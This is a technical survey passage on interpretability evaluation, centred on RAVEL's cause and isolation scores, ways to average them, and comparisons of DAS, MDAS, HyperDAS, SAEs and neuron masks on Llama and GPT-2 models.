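A method's training objective also affects its cause and isolation scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which ranks a model's components by their importance for an output, borrows the names "Cause" and "Iso" for two ways of training. "Cause" replaces the top-ranked components and trains for the source answer. "Iso" replaces all the others and trains for the base answer. Each does better on the metric that matches it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trains on pairs that test the target and pairs that test the other five attributes at a ratio of 5 to 1. If this ratio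 compares the total numbers of the two kinds of pairs, cause has a weight of 5/6 in training, compared with 1/2 in the loss that Huang and colleagues use for MDAS.

### Ways to combine the scores

The table shows three hypothetical methods and the two trivial interventions for a model with 96% accuracy and test entities that never share a value.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Plain average | Average with 1/4 weight on cause | Harmonic mean |
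|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Q | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | **0.68** |
| R | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| No intervention | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | **0.72** | 0.00 |
| Full replacement | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

P scores higher on the plain average and Q on the harmonic mean. P and Q could be the same method with different settings, such as DAS with 512 directions and DAS with 128.

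The harmonic mean of Cause (*C*) and Iso (*I*) is

$$H = \frac{2CI}{C+I} = D - \frac{(C-I)^2}{4D}$$

where *D* is the Disentangle score. In the second form, the fraction is a penalty for imbalance. It costs P 0.057 and Q less than 0.001, which outweighs P's lead of 0.02. The harmonic mean also gives zero to both trivial interventions. But it doesn't solve the problem of mixtures. The feature that changes everything in half of the pairs would have cause and isolation scores of 0.48 each on this model, and a harmonic mean of 0.48.

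A weighted average requires someone to decide how much isolation a point of cause is worth. If *w* is the weight on cause, P beats Q when *w* is above 0.45. A researcher who wants to change one fact in a model without side effects might choose a lower weight than one looking for any place where the fact has an influence. But if *w* is below about 0.28, doing nothing beats every method in the table, so a weight that low makes the ranking useless. A benchmark that pools both kinds of test prompt into one accuracy also computes a weighted average, with weights set by the number of prompts of each kind.

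RAVEL's Disentangle score is the plain average of the cause and isolation scores, so the weight of each untargeted attribute depends on how many there are. A city has five, which share half of the score equally, so each is worth one tenth. A continent feature that always changes the country too, but is otherwise perfect, has a cause score of 1, an isolation score of 0.8 and a Disentangle score of 0.9. Adding more attributes that nobody would expect to change would raise its isolation score, even if the feature stayed the same.

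The most cautious option is to report only which methods are undominated. A method is dominated if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Q dominates R, so Q ranks above R under the harmonic mean and under any average that gives both scores some weight. However, this rule removes only R from the table. It keeps both trivial interventions, because no method in the table scores higher than doing nothing on isolation or higher than full replacement on cause.

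The plain average is still in use. *C²R* (2026), which adds a training constraint to SAEs, reports about the same average with and without the constraint. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* focuses on one of the three RAVEL numbers in SAEBench because it has the least random variation. If the paper's unusual naming is accurate, that number is the score on the untargeted attribute alone, and a feature with no effect would get the best result.

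Researchers also use the average to pick each method's feature size, so changing the average can change the scores themselves as well as the ranking. If Huang and colleagues had tuned for the harmonic mean, some methods would have had different cause and isolation scores. Readers can recombine the published scores to test how much the ranking depends on the choice of average, but they can't recover the table that tuning for a different average would have produced.

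### Completeness and selectivity

Causal probing, a related line of research, has the same two requirements under other names. A researcher trains a classifier to read a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from a hidden vector, and then uses the classifier to alter the vector. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues call an intervention complete if it fully transforms the targeted property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They describe RAVEL as a broadly analogous framework.

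Unlike RAVEL, they don't use the model's answer to compute the scores. Separate classifiers, called validation probes, read the vector before and after the intervention and give a probability for each value of a property. For an intervention that should turn a singular subject into a plural one,

$$\mathrm{Completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P_{\text{target}}, P^{*}), \qquad \mathrm{Selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

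Here *P* is the probe's output before the intervention, *P̂* is its output afterwards, and *P\** puts all the probability on "plural". The distance *δ* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and *m* is the largest distance possible. For example, if the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.8 after the intervention, completeness is 0.8. If the probabilities for another property with two values go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, then *δ* is 0.2, *m* is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.78.

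Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores and compare it to the F1 score for classifiers. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but gets a low reliability score, much as a classifier that labels everything positive finds every positive case but gets a low F1 score.

They tested six interventions on the language model BERT. Each has an adjustable strength, and selectivity drops once the strength is high enough, as with feature size in RAVEL. At the most reliable settings in the final layer, AlterRep, which moves the vector to the other side of the classifier's boundary, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. FGSM, which follows the classifier's gradient, had a completeness of 0.89 and a selectivity of 0.40. INLP, which erases the property, had 0.33 and 0.78.

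All six interventions rank in the same order under the harmonic mean and the plain average. The harmonic means are 0.83, 0.55 and 0.46, and the plain averages are 0.86, 0.65 and 0.56. The ranking depends more on the weights, since INLP overtakes FGSM if completeness gets less than 40% of the total weight.

The choice of mean changes how methods rank in some later results. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three measures. On one grammar task with the small model Pythia-70M, FGSM had a completeness of 0.13 and a selectivity of 0.98, while PGD, another gradient-based method, had 0.30 and 0.66. The harmonic mean puts PGD ahead by 0.41 to 0.23. A plain average would put FGSM ahead by 0.56 to 0.48, even though FGSM barely changed the property it was supposed to change.

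### Whether a new country should bring a new continent

All of these rules treat a change in an untargeted attribute as an error. This is debatable when one attribute entails another. Suppose a researcher replaces a country feature and the model places Paris in Japan. The model then answers "Asia" when asked for the continent. RAVEL counts this as a failure of isolation, because Paris is in Europe. But any city in Japan is in Asia, so "Asia" also follows from the new country.

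Two mechanisms could produce this answer, and the isolation score is the same for both. The feature may contain the continent as well as the country, which means the method selected too much. Or it may contain only the country, and later layers compute the continent from it.

One argument for penalizing the answer is that it contradicts the causal account being tested. In that account, the model retrieves each attribute separately, so changing the country should not change the continent. If it does, the account is wrong about the model, and the score should be low. Huang and colleagues say that RippleEdits, a knowledge-editing benchmark, covers entailment between attributes, while RAVEL focuses on disentanglement.

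Keeping the base city's value is also more practical because it always gives the test a definite right answer. Following entailments can leave the answer undetermined. For example, if the continent of Paris changes to Asia, its country can no longer be France, but nothing determines which Asian country should replace it.

The opposing argument comes from knowledge editing, which changes a model's answer to a factual question. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argue that an edit to one fact implies updates to related facts, and built RippleEdits to test whether models make them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains the criteria. "Logical generalization" requires facts that follow from the edit to change with it, and "relation specificity"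 requires facts about independent relations to stay the same. By these criteria, if an edit places Paris in Japan, "Asia" would be the correct answer for its continent, and "Europe" would be a failure to update. *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes desired propagation from unintended side effects, whereas RAVEL's isolation score counts both as side effects.

The isolation requirement looks especially odd for timezones. Most of RAVEL's timezone values begin with a continent's name, as in "Asia/Shanghai". A perfect continent feature has to make the model place Paris in Asia while still giving it a timezone that begins with "Europe".

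Defenders of the isolation score can reply that editors and interpretability researchers have different goals. An editor wants a model whose answers are consistent after the change. An interpretability researcher wants to know what one piece of the hidden vector contains, and a consistent answer can hide the fact that the piece contains too much. (Mor Geva is an author of both RAVEL and RippleEdits, so the two benchmarks don't come from opposing camps.)

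They can also point out that models often fail to make these inferences. ChainEdit calls logical generalization the most challenging category of RippleEdits, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports the worst performance on questions that combine the edited fact with a second one. If models normally inferred the continent from the country, editing the country should also change the continent. This evidence is weak, though, because an edit may change the answer to one kind of question without changing the representation that the model reasons from.

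Edits also seem to disturb facts that have no logical connection to them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 edits from RippleEdits and found relation-specificity scores of 0.41 to 0.65 for conventional language models and 0.51 to 0.73 for diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. So a change in another attribute isn't by itself good evidence of an inference.

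Critics of the isolation score can specify which changes they expect, so they don't have to excuse every change. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out that the usual accuracy measure for interchange interventions checks only the answer that the causal account predicts, not the account itself. In their method, the researcher writes the expected answers as a rule. For RAVEL they keep Huang and colleagues' requirement, but the rule can also be a table with a separate answer for each combination of values. A researcher could therefore count "Asia" as the correct continent after a swap from France to Japan.

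This tests a different causal account, in which the model infers the continent from the country. The two accounts disagree only on pairs of cities from different continents, since a swap from Paris to Berlin should give "Europe" under both. But even if the model always answers "Asia" after a swap to Tokyo, the feature may simply contain the continent. Replacing the country at a later layer could help tell the difference. If the model has inferred the continent by then, the answer should remain "Europe".

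Another test is to look for a feature at the same layer that changes the country without changing the continent. If one exists, the inference isn't inevitable, and other features that change both probably contain more than the country. But a method that trains for isolation might also find directions that happen to block the inference, so this test isn't conclusive either.

The dispute has only a small effect on the overall scores. The effect of a new country on the continent contributes at most 0.1 to the country's Disentangle score. After averaging over attributes and entity types, it contributes at most 0.017 to the city score and 0.003 to the overall score. If critics objected to six such pairs of city attributes, the limits would be 0.10 and 0.02. That could reverse the order of two methods with similar scores, but it couldn't explain a large gap.

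## The seven-method comparison on Llama 2

Huang and colleagues ran the seven methods on Llama2-7B at the last token of each entity's name, using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other four entity types. The paper's main text describes a search over all 32 layers, and the appendix gives these two, so they presumably used the search to choose one layer per entity type. Any method that works best at another layer scores lower than it could.

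Each feature was tuned for the highest Disentangle score and then run once on the test data. The Entity split, which uses unfamiliar entities, has between 4,000 prompt pairs (for physical objects) and 15,000 (for cities). The Context split, which uses familiar entities in new wordings, has between 6,000 and 33,000 pairs.

### The overall ranking and its two halves

The table gives all scores as percentages, so 60.1 is 0.601 on the scale used so far. The Disentangle columns show the published ranking. The cause and isolation columns are unweighted means of the published figures for the five entity types. Huang and colleagues do not report these means.

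| Method | Entity: Disentangle | Cause | Isolation | Context: Disentangle | Cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 32.5 | 87.8 | 65.6 | 48.2 | 83.0 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 47.7 | 65.2 | 57.3 | 63.5 | 51.1 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 60.0 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 43.3 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 57.1 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 38.3 | 59.4 | 50.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 29.2 | 67.9 | 46.8 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
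| Full replacement | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | 39.5 | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 53.8 | 24.4 |

The four methods that train on the model's answers after a replacement rank highest on the Entity split. Doing nothing would score about 48. RLAP and the SAE score barely above that, and the top method scores only about 12 points above it.

The methods rank very differently on cause and isolation, the two halves of the score. On the Entity split, PCA is first on cause and last on isolation, while MDAS is first on isolation and sixth of seven on cause. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. In 15 of the 21 pairs of methods on this split, the method with the higher cause score has the lower isolation score, so tau is −0.43. On the Context split, this happens in 14 pairs, so tau is −0.33. With only seven methods, this is weak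 evidence of a general rule, since two random orders would disagree at least as much as the Entity rankings about one time in eight. But some disagreement is expected, because a larger feature tends to raise one score and lower the other.

On the Entity split, DAS scores about 4 points higher than DBM on both cause and isolation because it replaces directions instead of whole neurons. Adding the isolation loss to DAS lowers its cause score by 15 points and raises its isolation score by 23.

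Adding the same loss to DBM has a different effect on the Entity split, where it raises cause but slightly lowers average isolation, from 61.0 to 60.7. MDBM's Disentangle score is still 1.5 points higher than DBM's on this split, entirely because of the gain in cause, and 4.1 points higher on the Context split. The drop in isolation doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that multi-task supervision is better at isolating attributes. Isolation rises for cities and verbs and falls for the other three types. One reason it doesn't improve overall is that several DBM features did almost nothing. The feature for a laureate's birth year, for example, had an isolation score of 98.6 and a cause score of 0.3, which left little room to improve isolation.

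### What the separate scores can't settle

The comparison lists each method's cause and isolation scores at its best average of the two, so neither column necessarily shows the highest score a method could reach. PCA's best features were usually the largest ones tested, so its first place on cause mostly reflects how much of the vector it replaced. DAS could also reach a high cause score by replacing every direction, and could beat MDAS on isolation by replacing none.

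Tuning for the average can also push one method to opposite ends of the trade-off. On the Entity split, the SAE's feature for a city's country has a cause score of 70.0 and an isolation score of 40.4. Its feature for the city's language scores 5.0 on cause and 91.8 on isolation, for an average of 48.4, about what doing nothing would get. Four of the SAE's other city features resemble the language feature, with cause scores between 13.6 and 21.2. The SAE therefore ranks second on isolation partly because some of its interventions had little effect on anything.

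It is better to compare cause scores between methods with similar isolation scores, so the next table lists both scores, cause first, for each entity type on the Entity split.

| Method | City | Nobel laureate | Verb | Physical object | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 57.1 / 89.8 | 34.0 / 87.6 | 8.8 / 90.2 | 33.9 / 88.0 | 28.5 / 83.4 |
| DAS | 73.0 / 51.3 | 36.6 / 74.3 | 52.3 / 51.3 | 38.1 / 84.0 | 38.7 / 64.9 |
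| MDBM | 59.9 / 63.8 | 39.9 / 64.7 | 49.1 / 45.1 | 46.1 / 67.3 | 38.8 / 62.7 |
| DBM | 61.0 / 52.6 | 32.5 / 83.2 | 71.2 / 15.7 | 26.9 / 81.9 | 25.1 / 71.5 |
| RLAP | 46.2 / 51.6 | 27.0 / 84.7 | 65.0 / 18.8 | 28.7 / 72.5 | 24.5 / 69.2 |
| SAE | 23.7 / 81.9 | 33.6 / 62.9 | 44.0 / 52.1 | 25.8 / 79.6 | 19.1 / 63.0 |
| PCA | 42.2 / 35.2 | 50.9 / 21.2 | 78.6 / 4.0 | 52.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 35.1 |

For cities, DAS, DBM and RLAP all have isolation scores between 51 and 53, but their cause scores are 73.0, 61.0 and 46.2. This is good evidence that DAS is better than the other two on cities, because a different trade-off between the two scores can't explain the gap. For occupations, DAS, MDBM and the SAE have isolation scores of 63 to 65, but the SAE's cause score is half that of the other two. DAS and MDAS can't be compared this way on cities, because their isolation scores are almost 40 points apart.

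### How firm first place is

On the Entity averages, DAS beats MDBM, DBM and RLAP on both scores, and MDAS beats the SAE on both. That leaves PCA, DAS and MDAS. On the Context split, DAS also beats PCA on both scores, so only DAS and MDAS remain. The dispute over how to average is therefore mostly about which of these two is better.

On the Entity split, DAS overtakes MDAS when cause has more than about 0.60 of the weight. Above about 0.88, PCA overtakes DAS, although full replacement may well do better still. If an untouched model scores zero on cause and 95.4 on isolation, it beats MDAS when cause has less than about 0.19 of the weight. MDAS is therefore first between about 0.19 and 0.60, a range that includes equal weights. On the Context split, MDAS stays ahead of DAS until cause has about 0.68 of the weight.

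The harmonic mean gives a less stable answer because it isn't linear, so the result depends on whether one averages the scores before or after combining them. The order doesn't affect the plain average. The table lists the three best methods under each procedure, computed from the published cause and isolation scores.

| Procedure | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | MDAS 60.1, DAS 56.5, MDBM 53.7 | MDAS 65.6, DAS 57.3, MDBM 53.9 |
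| Harmonic mean of the overall cause and isolation scores | DAS 55.1, MDBM 52.8, DBM 50.7 | MDAS 61.0, DAS 56.6, MDBM 53.2 |
| Harmonic mean for each attribute, then averaged | MDBM 48.7, DAS 44.6, MDAS 42.1 | MDAS 58.1, DAS 50.7, MDBM 49.5 |

With unfamiliar entities, three reasonable procedures each rank a different method first, and MDAS comes fourth under the second procedure with a score of 47.4. With familiar entities, all three rank MDAS first. Its cause score is 16 points higher on the Context split than on the Entity split, while its isolation score is only 5 points lower. For a laureate's country of birth, the cause score of MDAS rises from 28.0 to 72.8. DAS gains as much on cause, but its isolation score falls by 14 points.

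Tuning for the harmonic mean might have lowered MDAS's isolation score somewhat and raised its cause score, but the published scores don't show how much the cause score would have risen.

MDAS beats the SAE on both the overall cause score and the overall isolation score, so no weighting of the two puts the SAE ahead. The only exception by entity type is the cause score for verbs, where the SAE has 44.0 and MDAS has 8.8.

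Some gaps between methods are too small to interpret. DAS beats MDAS on physical objects by 61.1 to 60.9, but the share of successes among 4,000 independent test pairs has a standard error of up to 0.8 points. The 0.2-point gap between RLAP and the SAE in the overall ranking calls for the same caution. Huang and colleagues report a single run per method, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary with different random starting values for training.

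### Cities and verbs

The difference between DAS and MDAS varies by entity type. The next table compares their features for cities and verbs on the Entity split.

| Target | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | MDAS: cause | MDAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| City: country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| City: language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| City: latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
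| City: longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| City: timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Verb: definition | 12.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 97.6 |
| Verb: past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 88.4 |
| Verb: pronunciation | 19.5 | 89.4 | 25.0 | 89.5 |
| Verb: singular | 85.8 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 85.4 |

For cities, the case for MDAS is strong. On each attribute, it scores 11 to 22 points lower than DAS on cause but 22 to 53 points higher on isolation. Country is the clearest example. When DAS replaces its country feature, the model keeps the base city's values for the other five attributes only 30.1% of the time, so the feature contains most of what the model has stored about the city. The MDAS feature still changes the country in about two thirds of cases and leaves the other attributes unchanged in more than four fifths. The average of MDAS's cause and isolation scores for cities is 73.4. If both tests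 use the same pairs of cities, this guarantees that at least 47% of interventions change the target and leave a randomly chosen other attribute unchanged.

For verbs, neither method separates the attributes much. The DAS feature for the past tense acts almost like full replacement, scoring 92.0 on cause and 11.9 on isolation. The MDAS feature acts almost like no intervention, scoring 1.2 on cause and 88.4 on isolation. The two scores average 52.0 for DAS and 44.8 for MDAS, close to what a trivial intervention would get, yet on cause alone DAS appears to beat MDAS by 91 points. The singular form ("he runs") shows the same pattern.

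This also explains why the order of averaging matters so much for the harmonic mean. DAS has balanced averages over the four verb attributes, 52.3 and 51.3, only because two of its features replace nearly everything and two change nearly nothing. Taking the harmonic mean of these averages gives 51.8, which hides the split. Taking the harmonic mean for each attribute and then averaging gives 24.4.

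Verbs account for more than half of the 15-point lead that DAS has over MDAS on average cause. Without verbs, the lead shrinks to 8 points and MDAS moves from sixth to fourth on cause. The harmonic means of the overall scores are then 55.5 for DAS, 53.9 for MDBM and 53.3 for MDAS. Verbs also contribute to PCA's first place on cause. Without them, PCA scores 46.8 and DAS scores 46.6.

It isn't certain why verbs are so hard. Every verb has its own past tense and singular form, and both contain most of the verb's letters. A feature that turns "walked" into "jumped" for a verb outside the training data may have to encode which verb it is, and then it also turns "walks" into "jumps". Two results fit this explanation. Linear classifiers got 0% on the past tense, pronunciation and singular of unfamiliar verbs, and the cause score of MDAS for the past tense is higher on familiar verbs but still only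 17.3.

Birth years and award years of Nobel laureates are a similar case. On unfamiliar laureates, no method has a cause score above 2.3 for the birth year. On the Entity split, the MDAS features for five of the 23 attributes have cause scores below 7. MDAS still gets between 43 and 52 points for each of them, almost entirely from isolation.

### Attributes that change together

We can't tell from an isolation score which other attribute changed, so Huang and colleagues drew heat maps for the six city attributes. Each column is the attribute whose feature they replaced, and each row is the attribute they asked for in the prompt. Each cell is the share of interventions after which the model answered with the source city's value. The diagonal contains the cause scores, and a method that separated the attributes perfectly would have low values everywhere else.

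With DAS, the continent and the timezone change no matter which feature is replaced. For example, replacing the continent feature changes the timezone in 62% of cases. The heat maps for RLAP, DBM and MDBM show a similar pattern. This is partly unsurprising because most timezone values contain a continent name. The MDAS heat map shows much less of this interference, especially between the continent and the language.

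Even MDAS has difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues write that MDAS "cannot isolate" these attributes and call the ripple effects seemingly unavoidable. Its isolation scores can still be high because each untargeted attribute makes up only a fifth of the score. The MDAS country feature has an isolation score of 82.7, but replacing it could change the language in up to 86% of cases. For the latitude feature, which scores 91.4, the longitude could change in up to 43% of cases. These are upper limits because the model's ordinary errors and changes in the other attributes also lower the isolation score.

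The two pairs are probably hard to separate for different reasons. A city's country usually determines its language, so a model could infer one from the other, or store them in one representation. A model may represent and retrieve latitude and longitude in much the same way. Methods with different training objectives all have trouble separating the same pairs, which makes it more likely that the difficulty comes from Llama2-7B and not from one of the methods. Still, all five supervised methods replace whole neurons or linear directions at a single token, so they could share a limitation.

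The scores also depend on the layer. Huang and colleagues followed the MDAS country feature through the layers on the Entity split. In early layers, the features MDAS learns fail on unfamiliar cities, so the cause score is low. From layer 8 the cause score is fairly high, but the isolation score is only about 0.5. The isolation score rises to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaks. The researchers conclude that the model gradually disentangles a city's attributes as it processes the name.

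Alternatively, the attributes may already be separate in earlier layers, but along curved surfaces or across several tokens, where MDAS can't find them. The later layers would then make the separation easier to detect without creating it. Scores measured at one token, with a method restricted to straight directions, can't distinguish these two accounts.

### Learning where to intervene

All seven methods leave the choice of token to the researcher. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead train a hypernetwork, a network that produces part of another system's parameters, to make this choice. They tested it on Llama3-8B with RAVEL's data and scores.

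HyperDAS takes a short description of the target, such as "the country of a city", along with the base prompt and the source prompt. It works in four steps.

1. A transformer with eight blocks reads the description. It can also attend to the hidden vectors that Llama3-8B computes for the two prompts. The result is a single vector that represents the target.
2. HyperDAS uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token. Each base token also has the option of no intervention.
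3. It computes a second vector *v* from the first and uses it to adjust a set of 128 perpendicular directions.
4. It replaces the base token's part along these directions with the source token's part, as in DAS.

During training, the second step can give a base token a mixture of several source tokens. During testing, HyperDAS keeps a pairing only if it has the highest score for both of its tokens, so the replacement is one-to-one. An extra training loss discourages pairings that would fail this rule.

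The adjustment in the third step is a Householder reflection. If *R′* is the shared matrix with the 128 directions as its rows, the directions for one target are

$$R = R'\left(I - 2\,\frac{v v^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

The bracket mirrors every direction in the plane at right angles to *v*. Mirroring doesn't change lengths or angles, so the directions stay perpendicular.

Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS at the last token of the entity, taking the best layer between 10 and 15 for each. The table lists the cause score first, then the isolation score. The last row gives the overall means, calculated from the rows above it.

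| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Mean | 64.4 / 87.4 | 72.5 / 96.8 | 64.1 / 89.8 |

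The published Disentangle scores are 76.0 for MDAS, 84.7 for HyperDAS and 76.9 for the symmetric variant. HyperDAS improves on MDAS in both the overall cause and isolation scores, so its lead doesn't depend on how one weights them. But within the laureate and occupation entity types, the cause scores are practically equal and the whole gain is in isolation.

These numbers aren't comparable with those from Llama2-7B because the models, attributes and training data all differ. Sun and colleagues used only two verb attributes (past tense and singular) and three occupation attributes. Their training data included all 3,552 cities and all 986 verbs in RAVEL, so the test measures success on new wordings with familiar entities. The high verb scores suggest that a model can keep a verb's past tense separate from its singular form, at least for verbs in the method's training data, so they don't contradict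 the explanation for why unfamiliar verbs are so hard.

HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one pass over the data on a city's country. A single HyperDAS can handle all entity types, with a published Disentangle score of 80.7, though its cause and isolation scores average to 81.7. A single symmetric HyperDAS for all types fails, with mean scores of 12.0 for cause and 97.6 for isolation, so it has mostly learned not to change the model's behavior.

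### Whether HyperDAS finds a feature or makes one

Sun and colleagues worry that a method this powerful could steer the model toward the right answers without describing how the model works. An early version of HyperDAS had learned such a shortcut. Suppose the target attribute is latitude and the base prompt asks which country Vienna is in. Because HyperDAS had access to the base prompt, it could detect the mismatch and not intervene. The model would then answer "Austria", as the isolation test requires, even if HyperDAS hadn't found a feature that separates latitude from country. To prevent this, the researchers hide the attribute and all later text in the base prompt from HyperDAS.

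Because training blends the replacements, HyperDAS can also get a nearly perfect score without finding an interpretable location. Sun and colleagues trained it on occupations with three strengths of the loss that encourages one-to-one pairings, and all three versions had Disentangle scores of about 94 when blending was allowed. Without this loss, HyperDAS spread the replacement from one source token to most of the base tokens. When the loss was too strong, it mixed all the hidden vectors together, which the researchers describe as closer to steering or editing, and it failed completely once they enforced one-to-one pairings.

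The one-to-one rule removes these solutions, but two features of the final design still make its scores hard to interpret as evidence of localization. First, HyperDAS often reads information from one token and writes it to another. For three-token city names, it reads from the last token of the source city in at least 95% of cases, but usually writes to the second-to-last token of the base city. If a token holds the country, reading and writing the country should both work there. Sun and colleagues built the symmetric variant for this reason, and its overall score is less than one point above that of MDAS. Its drop from the ordinary variant comes mostly from verbs, and it does slightly better than the ordinary variant on cities.

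Second, the directions can differ for every pair of prompts, since *v* depends on the hidden vectors of both. DAS and MDAS have to use one set of directions for all cities, while HyperDAS can use directions specific to Paris and Tokyo. An ablation, a test that removes one part of the system, gives some idea of how much this matters. Without the attention to the hidden vectors, the directions depend only on the written description, and the Disentangle score for cities drops from 82.4 to 76.1. MDAS scores 66.9, so more than half of HyperDAS's advantage over it doesn't require custom directions.

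Sun and colleagues defend their method partly by noting that the vectors *v* for the same attribute form a cluster, and they suggest that HyperDAS may separate attributes by assigning them to different subspaces. The reflection formula limits how different these subspaces can be. A reflection leaves every direction at right angles to *v* unchanged, so the adjusted subspace shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the original. The subspaces for any two attributes therefore share at least 126. Any difference between the country and continent features has to lie in the remaining two dimensions or in the choice of tokens.

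*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one feature often affects many concepts, and that operating in separate subspaces isn't enough to make features selective. In Llama3-8B, the vectors *v* for latitude and longitude are very similar, so the pair that MDAS couldn't separate in Llama2-7B looks entangled in this model too.

The choice of tokens is harder to explain in deep layers. At layer 15, HyperDAS mostly intervenes on the name of the base city, which fits the usual assumption about where a model stores a city's attributes. At layer 29, it often picks punctuation in prompts written as JSON records, which was not a known storage location for attributes. This could be a discovery about the model, since information about the city has to reach the end of the prompt somehow, or intervening there could just happen to push the answer in the right direction. The cause and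 isolation scores are equally high in both cases.

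## Comparisons of sparse autoencoders with neurons

In RAVEL's test on unfamiliar entities, the SAE had the lowest average cause score of the seven methods, well below DBM, which replaces ordinary neurons. DBM learns its mask from interventions, while a classifier picks the SAE's features. The SAE's low score could therefore come from the way RAVEL picked its features, or from the SAE's coordinates being worse than the neurons they come from.

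Chaudhary and Geiger removed this difference by training the same kind of mask on neurons and on SAE coordinates. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 neurons in each hidden vector, and the task was to separate a city's country from its continent.

### One mask for neurons and SAEs

GPT-2 small is not very capable, so every prompt begins with five worked examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". Chaudhary and Geiger kept only the 40 cities that have one-token names and whose country and continent the model gets right. They built 1,600 interventions for each target and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The split is random, so the test cities also occur in training.

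Training optimizes the mask for both cause and isolation, as in MDBM, and the loss does not penalize large masks. DAS serves as the ceiling, and here it learns its rotation together with a mask over the rotated directions.

All four SAEs were public. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design, and OpenAI's is a TopK SAE. Apollo Research trained the other two with an extra loss that penalizes changes in the model's output ("end-to-end" training). For one of these, the loss also penalizes changes in the hidden vectors of later layers. The table lists the cause score first, then the isolation score, both in percent.

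| Coordinates | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 | 98 / 91 | 93 / 99 |
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 | 97 / 49 | 46 / 98 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 | 88 / 53 | 48 / 91 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 | 79 / 48 | 45 / 79 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 | 66 / 22 | 18 / 61 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end and later layers | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 | 66 / 22 | 18 / 61 |

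Only the OpenAI SAE scores about as well as the neurons. For the country, its average of cause and isolation is 73 at layer 1 and 70 at layer 5, compared with 71 and 73 for neurons. Neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. With 320 test interventions per target, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 40 cities. The other three SAEs score below the neurons at every layer where Chaudhary and Geiger tested them.

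These results suggest that the selection step explains part of the low cause score in RAVEL. With a learned mask, the OpenAI SAE transfers the country in 95% of cases at layer 1. But the continent stays the same in only 51% of cases, so the selected feature does not isolate the country from the continent. The feature that RAVEL's classifier picked for a city's country had the same weakness.

### What the neuron mask does

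At layer 1, the neuron mask for the country replaces 89% of the neurons, and the mask for the continent replaces 12%. These add up to about 100% because the neurons left out of a mask that works for the country form a mask that works for the continent. Suppose the country mask copies the values of 680 neurons from Tokyo into Paris and leaves the other 88 alone. The right answers are then Japan for the country and Europe for the continent. A continent mask that copies those other 88 values from Paris into Tokyo produces the same mixed vector, and the right answers are the same.

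With only two attributes, a feature for the country and the remaining neurons as a feature for the continent therefore pass or fail together, apart from small differences between the prompts. As a result, the cause score for each attribute is close to the isolation score for the other. For neurons at layer 1, the cause and isolation scores are 96 and 46 for the country and 48 and 97 for the continent, so the second pair adds little independent evidence. The isolation score here also depends on a single other attribute, whereas RAVEL tests five for each city feature.

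In both cases the mixed vector comes mostly from one city, and the model names that city's country almost every time. It gives the other city's continent, as the test requires, in just under half of the cases. Some of these successes need no separation of country from continent, because the two cities can be on the same continent. There are 1,600 interventions, or 40 × 40, so the data seem to include every pairing, even Paris with Berlin and Paris with itself.

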